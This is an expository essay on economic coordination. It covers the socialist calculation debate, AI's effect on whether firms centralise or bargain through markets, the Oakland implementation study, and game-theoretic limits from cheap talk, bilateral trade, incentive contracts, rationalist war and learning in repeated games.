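Lange's scheme from the 1930s was a better answer to Hayek than the computer he proposed in 1967. The planning board in the earlier scheme didn't need to know how any factory worked. Managers and customers would reveal some of what they knew by responding to the board's prices, and the board could learn it by watching for shortages. The computer would need all of that information in advance. But the board would have to post a price for every variety of every good and change it as quickly as circumstances changed.

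### AI and what the manager knows

If the obstacle is data, AI might remove it by gathering that data. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can, weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn what local people know into records that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more of them.

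The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. No contract can cover everything, so nobody can require a manager to put effort into learning her neighbourhood's tastes. Her effort depends on what she expects to gain from it, which depends partly on who owns the café. The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join.

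Let *v* be what a little extra effort by one manager adds when she works with headquarters and her own café alone. Two numbers then decide who should own the cafés:

- λ is how many times more her effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α is the share of *v* that she could produce without headquarters, if she owned her café.

Part of the manager's reward is the same whoever the owner is. The rest is λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns hers, so central ownership rewards her more when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds. If a manager could produce 40% of *v* by herself (α = 0.4), coordination would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.2 to guarantee that central ownership is better.

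To reflect Hayek's argument, the model can also assume that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and that she cannot transfer this knowledge to anyone else. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when it is dealing with only one manager. The manager's reward under central ownership drops from λ*v*/6 to *v*/6, so she works harder if she owns the café, while headquarters works just as hard as before. The managers should therefore be the owners. If AI can extract their knowledge, however, the assumption fails and the earlier condition applies again.

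The same model gives a rough estimate of how much processing power helps. If headquarters can handle only *K* of its *N* cafés at once, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés, which seems hopeless, but only about 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100. This calculation assumes that headquarters already has the managers' knowledge, so it measures how much processing power helps once the data have arrived.

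Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mainly from American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a computer system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder Debbi Fields. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

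These cases show that a firm can collect much of what Hayek's man on the spot used to know. A firm whose tills record every sale of peppermint ice cream may learn more about its customers than the shopkeeper knew. But most of the evidence concerns older information technology, and retail chains could have grown for other reasons, such as cheap transport or easy credit for buying rivals. Walmart also plans its shelves using prices it didn't set. It knows what a lorry costs because other companies bid for lorries. Its success shows that planning can work on a very large scale inside a market, which fits Coase's account of the firm, but it doesn't test whether planning could work without a market.

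Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several limits. They note that machines have trouble with rare cases that leave little data and with tastes peculiar to one person, though they expect AI to shrink these gaps. Some of their examples of human superiority may soon be out of date. But greater intelligence cannot remove delays caused by distance. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions alone because a radio signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Contracts would stay incomplete even in an economy run entirely by machines, because the machines would create new situations for the contracts to cover.

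In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions which way the knowledge would flow. He points out that a franchise has usually written down much of the local work in a manual already, while the unwritten skill is often at headquarters, among the people who understand marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that skill available to everyone, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage her stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model allows for this, though they expect centralisation to win wherever coordination matters enough. Both sides cite a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that one person will someday run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take it as a sign of concentration, and Goldfarb suggests it could just as well mean radical decentralisation.

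Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one company supports conclusions about command economies. This doubt seems justified, because in the model everyone knows what the output is worth, and the only question is who should own the cafés. Mises and Hayek thought the central problem was finding out what things are worth.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) defend the Austrian position, arguing that advances in computing "cannot replace the competitive discovery process" that takes place in markets. If they are right, more sensors would not solve the planner's problem, because some of the data the planner needs exists only when people compete.

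Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, challenge the conclusions that Austrian economists draw from their picture of the market, and argue that technical progress affects whether socialist planning is feasible.

The managers of a bakery chain may have a record of every sale it has ever made and still not know whether people in Leeds will pay £4 for a new kind of pastry. More intelligence would improve their guess, since a good forecaster can learn from sales of similar pastries, but to do better than guess, someone has to put the pastry on sale. A central planner can do that as well as a private baker can, by trying it in five shops and watching what happens. Markets are therefore not the only way to discover what people will buy, and cheap, well-designed experiments should let a planner discover more than Lange's board could have.

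Experiments use up materials and take as long as customers need to make up their minds. They are also harder to run with a steelworks than with a pastry. A competitive market tries many ideas at once, including some that a sensible planning committee would have rejected, and the people who back them lose their own money if they are wrong. A planner could copy this variety by letting many people run their own trials with resources they control, but that would hand back much of the decision-making that central planning was supposed to take over.

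### When bargaining becomes cheap

AI could also strengthen markets by lowering the costs that Coase described. In a 2025 chapter, *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider AI agents, software that searches, negotiates and buys on a person's behalf. Such software might learn prices, agree terms, write contracts and check that people keep to them, all at very low cost. In the oven example, cutting the cost of the deal from $25 to $5 would get the oven repaired and leave the two parties $15 better off.

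An AI agent can also bargain in ways that a person wouldn't bother with. It doesn't get bored, so it can carry on many negotiations at once and start them very early, for instance by looking in January 2026 for a house to rent in the summer of 2027. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could make better market designs practical too. Economists have known since 1962 how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. But the procedure requires each side to rank its options, and people don't want to rank thousands of jobs. An AI agent could draw up the ranking from a description of what the person wants.

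An AI agent would still have to know what the person it acts for wants, which is Hayek's knowledge problem on the scale of a single household. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale. A buyer may care about schools, light, noise, the journey to work and many other things, some of which she will only discover by walking round the house. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to delegate simple choices sooner than complicated ones.

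Making bargaining easier for each person may not reduce friction for everyone. When an application takes almost no effort to write, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick out the right candidate. A carefully written letter used to be a sign that the applicant really wanted the job, but it stops being one when software can produce a thousand. Sellers can respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same product by making search easy, but it largely did not. If a platform supplies the AI agent, the agent may also steer its user towards products the platform wants to sell. Charging a small fee for each application or message would reduce the volume by deliberately restoring some friction.

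Much of the chapter is forecasting, and it leaves open the net effect on welfare. It also fits poorly with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's expectation that AI will produce larger firms. By Coase's reasoning, firms should shrink when markets become cheaper to use, because a company that can easily buy a service has less reason to employ someone to provide it. AI seems likely to lower both the cost of directing employees and the cost of making deals. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further, and that could well differ between a supermarket and a law firm.

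### Seventy clearances in Oakland

A public programme often needs the consent of offices that the person in charge neither employs nor commands. *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, is the best-known study of this problem. In 1966 the federal Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million to Oakland, California. The money was to pay for public works, including an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal, and to create some 3,000 jobs, chiefly for unemployed black residents. Several years later the construction was only partly finished and few of the jobs had appeared.

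Hardly anyone had opposed the programme, the money was available, and the main parties had agreed on the aim at the start. But Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 30 points where somebody had to make a decision, and about 70 separate clearances that the programme needed. People who supported the aim still delayed the programme because they had other projects, their own rules restricted them, or they had no power to act.

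If each of the 70 clearances has probability *p* of approval, independently of the others, and one refusal stops the programme, it goes through with probability *p*⁷⁰. At 90% each, that is about 0.06%, and even seven clearances would bring the chance below half. At 99% each, the chance for all 70 is about 49%. For the programme to have a 90% chance, each clearance would need about a 99.85% chance of approval.

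Governments do finish complicated projects, although these figures, taken literally, imply that they almost never would. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982), the political scientist Elinor Bowen pointed out that officials can persist after a refusal, that they can negotiate several clearances as a package, and that early agreements make later ones more likely. Each of these greatly raises the calculated chance of success.

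The first assumption is that the 70 officials decide independently, but they read the same newspapers and watch the same mayor. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the programme has strong political backing. With that backing, each official agrees with probability 99.9%; without it, each agrees only about half the time. Any one official still agrees 90% of the time on average, but the chance that all 70 agree is now about 75% instead of 0.06%. If they all simply followed the mayor, it would be 90%. The outcome then depends mostly on whether the programme has political backing, which a good political forecaster may be able to predict.

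A refusal also need not be final. If the programme's managers can ask once more after each refusal, with a fresh 90% chance of approval, each clearance has a 99% chance of being granted and the programme has a 49% chance of getting them all. A third attempt raises these chances to 99.9% and 93%. Asking again works when the official was busy or the form was wrong. It works much less well when he refused because the programme would hurt his department, since it still would.

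Persistence also takes time. With up to three attempts at each clearance, the managers should expect to make about 78 requests. If each request takes three weeks and they have to make them one at a time, the process takes about four and a half years, even though nearly everyone eventually agrees. This fits Oakland better than the 0.06% figure does, because the programme there suffered more from delay than from outright refusal.

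Packaging reduces the number of points at which a programme can fail. If the managers can group 70 clearances into seven packages of ten, and each package has a 90% chance of passing, the programme's chance of success rises to 48%. A second attempt at each package would raise it to 93%. A package may be harder to pass than any single item in it, and if each has only an 80% chance, the programme's chance without second attempts is 21%. But a package also lets people trade, so the port may accept a road it doesn't want in return for a terminal it wants.

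A more intelligent manager would be better at most of this. She could work out whose consent sways the others, prepare answers to objections in advance, and put together deals that give each office something it wants. Raising her chance at each clearance from 90% to 99% would make her nearly eight hundred times as likely to get all 70. But she can't make the other offices answer sooner, and her skill helps least with those that stand to lose. With those offices, she needs something to offer in exchange or the authority to go ahead without them. If a new law cut the 70 clearances to ten, a mediocre manager with a 90% chance at each would succeed about 35% of the time.

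Legislators who want to make such a cut have to decide which clearances to drop, and some exist for good reason. An engineer who holds up a terminal may know that the ground is too soft to build on, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek worried about losing. In Oakland, the federal agency itself added a hurdle by requiring employers to submit plans for hiring unemployed residents. Without that requirement, the agency might have got its hangar sooner, but it would have had less say over who got the jobs.

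## Hidden interests and the limits of incentives

The programme's manager in Oakland could win over an office that stood to lose by offering it something in return. To do this without offering more than necessary, she would have to know how much the office stood to lose, and an office that expects compensation has good reason to exaggerate. Economists study such problems with models in which everyone reasons perfectly and expects everyone else to do the same. Any failures that remain in these models come from people wanting different things and being unable to see what others know or do, not from a lack of intelligence.

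### Advice from someone with an interest

Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on flood defences and relies on an engineer to tell her how serious the danger is. Whatever the danger, he wants somewhat more spending than she does. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser like him can tell a decision-maker like her, assuming that she cannot check what he says and that sending a message does not in itself make him better or worse off.

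In the standard example, the danger *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The minister chooses a level of spending *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)², so she wants spending to equal the danger. The engineer loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so he wants spending to exceed the danger by *b*. Both know his bias *b*, which is 0.1 here.

If the minister believed any exact figure he gave, the engineer would add 0.1 to the truth. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1, so he would have to add 0.2, and so on without end. A vaguer report can be believable, because a lie would then move her decision too far. Suppose he says only whether the danger is below or above some cut-off *x*. She responds with the middle of the range he names, which is *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. When the danger is exactly *x*, he must be indifferent between the two answers, so the spending he wants, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between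 them:

*x* + *b* = *x*/2 + 1/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the minister spends 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is 0.25, the engineer wants her to spend 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below 0.3".

He cannot credibly say anything more precise, because the same reasoning requires each range to be 4*b*, or 0.4, longer than the one below it, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0.01, he could choose among seven statements. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the cut-off disappears and nothing he says is believable. Sobel (2007) adds in his lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, that even with a small bias there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the listener ignores him.

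The minister's average loss is 0.083 without advice and 0.031 with the two-part report, and it would be zero if the engineer told her everything. The engineer's average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if he could make her believe exact and honest figures. Greater intelligence wouldn't help the minister, because she already knows his aims and draws the right conclusion from his report. A leader whose informants mostly want to please him, as Putin's reportedly did before the invasion of Ukraine, can face the same problem with a much larger bias.

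The minister could make better use of the engineer's knowledge by letting him control the budget. He would always spend 0.1 too much, but she would lose only 0.01 as a result. Even with a bias of 0.25, when his advice is worthless, she would lose 0.0625 by letting him decide, less than the 0.083 she loses by deciding without information. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, found a similar result when the listener faces many possible actions and knows little about their effects. In their model, advice can be efficient, but the outcome is exactly what the adviser would have chosen with full authority.

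Other changes to the model help less. Lu (2017) found that consulting several advisers helps most when their biases are small and opposite, but the listener still doesn't learn everything if the advisers' observations may be slightly wrong. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that an unreliable channel can improve communication. When a low report may be an error, the listener doesn't lower her decision as far, so an adviser who wants a high decision has less reason to avoid sending a low report. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015), the adviser chooses what to find out, at a cost. He passes on everything he learns, but he may choose not to learn what the listener most needs to know.

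### Bargaining over a hidden value

The café owner with the broken oven would pay up to $100 for a repair, and the repairman would do it for anything above $80, but haggling cost them too much. Suppose haggling is now free. Each knows only their own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. They both write down a price at the same time, and if hers is higher than his, he does the repair for the average of the two.

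*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium of this game that two other economists had found. The owner offers two thirds of her value plus $8.33. The repairman asks for two thirds of his cost plus $25, if his cost is low enough for a deal to be possible. So even an owner who values the repair at $100 offers only $75, and a repairman with a cost of $80 refuses. The oven stays broken, although a deal would have created $20 of value and negotiating it was free.

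Neither has made a mistake. If the owner offered more, she would make a few more deals but pay more in every deal she would have made anyway. The repairman faces the same trade-off, so he asks for about $52 when his cost is $40. When both bargain this way, they make a deal only if the repair is worth at least $25 more to her than it costs him.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can secure every worthwhile trade. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

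- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap, so the traders can't be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile.
- Both traders care only about their average gain, and either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

The proof does not have to examine every possible way of bargaining. Under any procedure, a mediator could privately ask each side for their value and then make the moves that a person with that value would have made. The results would be the same, and neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator would then make moves suited to the wrong value. This revelation principle means that if no procedure that makes honesty pay can secure every worthwhile trade, then no procedure can.

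A mediator can remove the incentive to lie by charging the owner the repairman's cost and paying the repairman the owner's value, since neither can then improve their own price by lying. But each of them receives the whole gain from the trade, so the mediator hands out twice what the trade creates. With values and costs spread evenly from $0 to $100, the average shortfall is $16.67, or 1/6 of the range, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no scheme can do it for less. To carry out every worthwhile trade, an outsider would have to put in as much money, on average, as the trades produce.

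Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4 of the range, and the two written prices already achieve this. The average gain is then 9/64 of the range, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The traders miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the deals with the least to gain. If they can trade only through a broker who maximises his own profit, he restricts trade to differences of at least 1/2 of the range, which loses half the possible gain.

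These results depend on their assumptions. Suppose the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, with equal chances. A fixed price of $2 then secures every worthwhile trade, because neither side can gain by lying about their cost or value. But if there is even a small chance of every value in between, the theorem applies again. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. They found that two people can then trade efficiently if their hidden information doesn't affect their preferences too much. In a later version, they added that strong enough risk aversion can also make efficient trade possible.

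Having more traders also helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many papers showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. In a large market, one person's bid hardly moves the price, so traders gain little by misstating what the good is worth to them. Competition thus removes most of this problem without anyone learning more about how much others value the good.

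### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Sometimes a person's actions are hidden. Suppose the café owner opens a second café and hires a manager she cannot watch. Economists call the owner a principal, someone who needs a task done, and the manager is a delegate, who does the task but has her own goals. The owner sees the café's profit, which depends on the manager's effort but also on the weather and luck. A flat wage gives the manager no financial reason to work hard. A wage tied to profit gives her one, but it also makes her income uncertain, and if she dislikes risk, the owner has to offer her higher average pay to get her to take the job.

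Bengt Holmström analysed this trade-off in a 1979 paper, and he and Paul Milgrom took it further in 1987. In the simplest version of their model, profit is the manager's effort *e* plus luck, which averages zero and has variance *s*². Effort costs her *ce*²/2. She receives a fixed sum plus a share β of the profit, and bearing the risk costs her *r*β²*s*²/2, where *r* measures how much she dislikes it. The best share follows in three steps:

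1. The manager works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it earns her, so *ce* = β and her effort is β/*c*.
2. The owner and manager together gain the effort minus its cost and the cost of the risk, which is β/*c* − β²/2*c* − *r*β²*s*²/2.
3. This is largest when β = 1/(1 + *rcs*²).

The fixed sum only divides the gain between them, and the owner sets it just high enough for the manager to accept the job.

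If *rcs*² equals 1, the best share is one half. The manager then works half as hard as she would if the owner could see her effort and pay for it directly, and their joint gain is also half as large. Suppose the owner finds a measure of the manager's work whose typical error *s* is half as large. The variance falls to a quarter of what it was, and the best share rises to 80%. Effort and the joint gain also rise to 80% of what they would be if the owner could see the manager's effort. Better measurement gives the owner more control because the owner can reward results more strongly without making the manager's income depend so much on luck.

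Intelligence can supply some of this improvement. Holmström showed that any measure that gives information about effort beyond what profit gives is worth using in the contract. If three quarters of the variance comes from weather and other things that affect every café in town alike, the owner can remove that part by comparing her café with many others. This raises the best share from 50% to 80%. She may already have the figures, so an owner who hadn't thought of the comparison would gain by being cleverer. But the rest of the luck is specific to her café, and she would need information beyond these figures to tell whether a bad month came from roadworks outside the door or from idleness.

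Tying pay to one well-measured part of a job can also lead people to neglect the rest. Holmström and Milgrom considered this problem in a 1991 paper on delegates with several tasks. A manager whose pay depends heavily on this month's profit may stop training her staff, because the training shows up in profit only later, if at all. The best share can then be much lower than the formula gives, and is sometimes zero.

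The formula gives the best contract among those in which pay rises in a straight line with profit. The British economist James Mirrlees had shown that when luck follows a bell curve, a principal can in theory get almost perfect effort by threatening a ruinous penalty for extremely bad results, because a lazy manager would be much more likely to suffer it than a hard-working one, who almost never would. But the principal would have to be able to impose nearly unlimited penalties and know the exact odds of very rare events. In 1987, Holmström and Milgrom explained why real contracts are often simpler. If the manager can adjust her effort during the year as results come in, she has a reason to relax once she is safely past a sharp threshold, whereas a straight-line contract gives her the same reason to work every day.

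### What loosens these limits

Checking what an adviser says can completely remove the problem of biased advice, but only if the check rules out the particular lie he wants to tell. Sobel describes what happens if the engineer, who wants to exaggerate the danger, can prove that it is *at least* as high as it really is. He offers this proof when the danger is at its highest, so the minister concludes that an engineer who doesn't offer it has seen less danger. He therefore also proves the next-highest level, and so on down, until she always learns the truth. This doesn't work if he can only prove that the danger is *no higher* than it really is, because such a proof doesn't stop him from exaggerating.

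Repeated dealing can make the engineer honest even if the minister can check his figures only afterwards. Suppose she believes his exact figures until she catches him in a lie, and from then on believes only "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". One lie spares him a loss of 0.01, but afterwards his average loss per decision is 0.041 instead of 0.01. He therefore does better by staying honest if there is always at least about a one in four chance that she will consult him again. Even with a bias of 0.25, when one-off advice would be useless, he stays honest if that chance is at least 43%. But this works only if the minister eventually learns the true danger, which could take decades if floods are rare.

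Bringing the engineer's interests closer to the minister's improves the advice even if she can't check it. With a bias of 0.01, the engineer's seven possible statements eliminate about 96% of the loss she would suffer without advice. But to choose an adviser who shares her aims, she has to know what the candidates want, and those who want the job have a reason to hide any disagreement.

Incentive schemes can also use what people know about one another. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) showed that a seller can sometimes do as well as if she knew exactly what each bidder would pay. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at either $100 or $200, with equal chances, and there is an 80% chance that their values match. The seller asks for their values, gives the painting to whoever reports the higher one, tosses a coin if they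 tie, and charges the winner that value.

A $200 bidder might claim to value the painting at only $100. She would then win only if the other bidder also reported $100 and she won the coin toss. This has a 10% chance of happening and would gain her $100, so the lie is worth $10 on average. To deter her, the seller attaches a bet to every report of $100. The bidder receives $5 if the other bidder also reports $100 and pays $20 if the other reports $200. For an honest $100 bidder, this bet is worth 0.8 × $5 − 0.2 × $20 = $0 on average. For a lying $200 bidder, it is worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $20 = −$15, which more than cancels the $10 gain. Both bidders therefore tell the truth, and the seller collects the painting's full value to the winner.

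The trick depends on strong assumptions. If the chance that the values match is only 51%, the bets have to exceed $600 in each direction, for a painting worth at most $200. If the values are independent, no bet works. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites earlier work showing that the result also fails if bidders are risk-averse or can lose only a limited amount. Collusion defeats the trick too, since two $200 bidders who both claimed $100 would each collect $5, and one would get the painting for half its value.

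The seller also needs to know exactly how the bidders' values relate to their beliefs about each other. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed why this matters. The bets separate bidders by their beliefs about others, so they cannot separate two people who have the same beliefs but value the painting differently. A more intelligent seller could design better bets, but she would still need the right information and wealthy bidders.

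### Why rational states can end up fighting

States often bargain with no court to check their claims or enforce their agreements. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why this sometimes leads to war, even between rational leaders who consider its costs. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the stakes, both prefer peace when A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

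Because war wastes resources, such a bargain exists as long as neither state likes gambling and they can divide what is at stake. Fearon doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible, since states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) went further and argued that when a dispute seems indivisible, the real problem is that the states can't rely on each other to keep an agreement.

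One obstacle to finding the bargain is private information. If both states were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. Rational states would agree about the odds if they shared what they knew, but each has a reason to overstate its strength or its willingness to fight in order to get a better deal. In Fearon's model, state A decides how much to seize without knowing how costly state B would find a war. Letting B first announce how determined it is makes no difference. If A seized less after a tough announcement, B would make one however costly it found war, so A ignores whatever B announces, just as the minister ignores an engineer with too large a bias.

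On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffing state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but mobilising is convincing partly because it makes war more likely.

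Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, and the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have made concessions. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

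Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objected that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since states with secrets usually don't fight. He concluded that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This limits how well anyone could use Fearon's theory to predict a war, but it doesn't refute Fearon, who was looking for the ways in which rational bargaining can fail.

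Fearon himself also questioned whether secrets about military strength often cause wars. If they did, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should conclude that it is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He therefore suggested that disagreements about strength may come less from secrets than from the difficulty of predicting how a complicated war would go. More intelligent or better-advised leaders could avoid some of the wars that these disagreements cause.

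They would find it harder to avoid a war caused by a commitment problem. Commitment means giving up one's own options in a way that others can see and rely on, which can be an advantage. Suppose two states dispute a province that yields $1 billion a year. Each values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment this year, so the province is worth $10 billion in total. War would cost each side $2 billion. The weaker state has a 30% chance of winning this year, but both know its chance will be 70% from next year on.

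If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × $10 billion − $2 billion = $5 billion. If it waits, the rising state will be able to demand 90% of the income every year, because the declining state would then do no better by fighting. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's income, waiting is worth only $1.9 billion to the declining state, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a permanent division that gave the declining state 60% of the income. This would be worth $6 billion to the declining state and $4 billion to the rising state, which can expect only $1 billion from fighting now. But the rising state cannot bind itself to this division once it is stronger, so they fight even though neither has any secrets and each understands the other's motives perfectly.

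Fearon thought that fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, although he did not think it caused the war by itself. Repeated dealing doesn't always solve commitment problems. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and the victim could not retaliate. They need a sheriff who can enforce a truce. Without such an enforcer, a rising state may be able to avoid an attack by limiting or sharing its new strength. In classical balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

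## Why rational players can fail to learn each other's behaviour

Most of the bargainers and advisers in these models deal with each other only once, so they have little chance to learn what the others want. People who meet every day can watch what the others do, but even rational people may never learn to predict one another. Foster and Young proved that this happens in some very simple games, however long the players play and however cleverly they learn.

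### Matching pennies for treats

Their example is matching pennies played for treats instead of dollars. Even wins when the coins match, Odd wins when they differ, and the loser buys the winner a treat. Even gets an ice cream cone for two heads and a milk shake for two tails. Odd gets a coke if Even shows heads and Odd shows tails, and a bag of chips if Even shows tails and Odd shows heads. They play once a day and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each treat or minds paying for it.

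Suppose first that both players care only about today's round. For ten days Odd has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. Even notices the pattern, expects tails next, and decides to show tails. But if Odd predicts equally well, she expects him to show tails, so she shows heads and his forecast is wrong.

The same thing happens whenever a forecast makes both players sure what to do. One player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so if both make definite choices and forecast correctly, one of them would do better by switching. For both forecasts to be accurate, at least one player must randomise and the other must roughly know the odds, as in the one-dollar game, where both expect fifty-fifty odds.

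However, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose Odd values the chips at 90 cents and the coke at $1.05, and that buying a cone costs her $1.10 and buying a shake costs her 95 cents. If she thinks Even will show heads with probability *p*, her expected winnings are:

- from showing heads: 0.90(1 − *p*) − 1.10*p* = 0.90 − 2*p*
- from showing tails: 1.05*p* − 0.95(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 0.95

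These are equal only if *p* is 0.4625. If she estimates *p* at 0.46, heads is worth one cent more, so she shows heads for certain.

Her forecast almost certainly isn't exactly 0.4625. It depends on her starting beliefs and the coins both have shown so far, but not on her own tastes, which Even doesn't know and so can't act on. Ten days of play can produce 4¹⁰ different records, so she has at most about a million possible forecasts, and her tastes would have to fit one of them exactly. If her tastes can lie anywhere in a continuous range, the chance of that is zero. The chance stays zero with more days of play, because the possible records can still be listed one by one, and even an infinite list of single values has zero chance of including a value drawn from a continuous range.

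So neither player ever randomises, and every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast. The economist James Jordan used this argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn to play an equilibrium that requires them to randomise. Foster and Young later extended the result to players who plan ahead.

### The theorem and its proof

Foster and Young start from a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In every equilibrium of the game, both players must randomise over all of their actions, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous range of width λ. Both players know the distribution of these amounts, but each sees only their own payoffs. They then repeat the game forever with the same payoffs, and each sees all of the other's actions.

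The players may start with any beliefs and learn from the record in any way. They may care about the future as much as they like, provided they value each day slightly less than the one before. Each player is rational, meaning that after every possible history they follow the plan that is best given their own forecast.

Let *p*ₜ be Even's forecast on day *t* of the probability that Odd will show heads, and let *q*ₜ be the probability with which she really intends to show it. Even learns to predict Odd if, with probability one, his average squared error shrinks to nothing as the number of days *T* grows:

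(1/*T*) × [(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + … + (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)²] → 0, with the last term taken at *t* = *T*

This is a lenient standard. A player could be completely wrong on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on and still meet it, because that is only 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 days and 1,000 in the first million. But a player who always predicts fifty-fifty, when the opponent is always certain what to do, has a squared error of 0.25 every day and so never learns, even by this standard.

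By the theorem, if λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs (all but a set with total probability zero), it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even allowing for rare exceptions.

A weaker result covers every finite game. If the random amounts follow a bell curve, they have no upper limit, so they may turn any game into something like matching pennies. The probability of failure is therefore positive, but it could be tiny, for instance when two drivers are choosing which side of the road to drive on and both mainly want to avoid a crash.

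Patience makes the main theorem harder to prove. Patient players might respond to each other's past moves by fixed rules that involve no coin tossing, and an opponent might learn to predict those rules. Foster and Young rule this out by supposing that both players do learn and deriving a contradiction. For matching pennies, the argument runs as follows:

1. If both learn, there must come a time when both will very probably forecast accurately for the next *m* days, however large *m* is.
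2. Each player can roughly break even by tossing a fair coin every day, so neither expects to do much worse than that. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so if both forecast accurately, neither can expect to do much better than break even either.
3. If Even were almost certain to show a particular side tomorrow, Odd would know it. She could win tomorrow's round and toss a fair coin from then on, which would be worth more than step 2 allows her to expect. So both must be randomising tomorrow, and by repeating the argument, on each of the *m* days.
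4. A player who randomises on all those days must be indifferent between showing heads every time and showing tails every time. Now imagine raising what the player gets from showing heads. If *m* is large enough, the days after that hardly matter, so always showing heads becomes steadily more attractive compared with always showing tails. The two plans can be equally good at only one point, and a random draw from a continuous range has no chance of landing exactly there.

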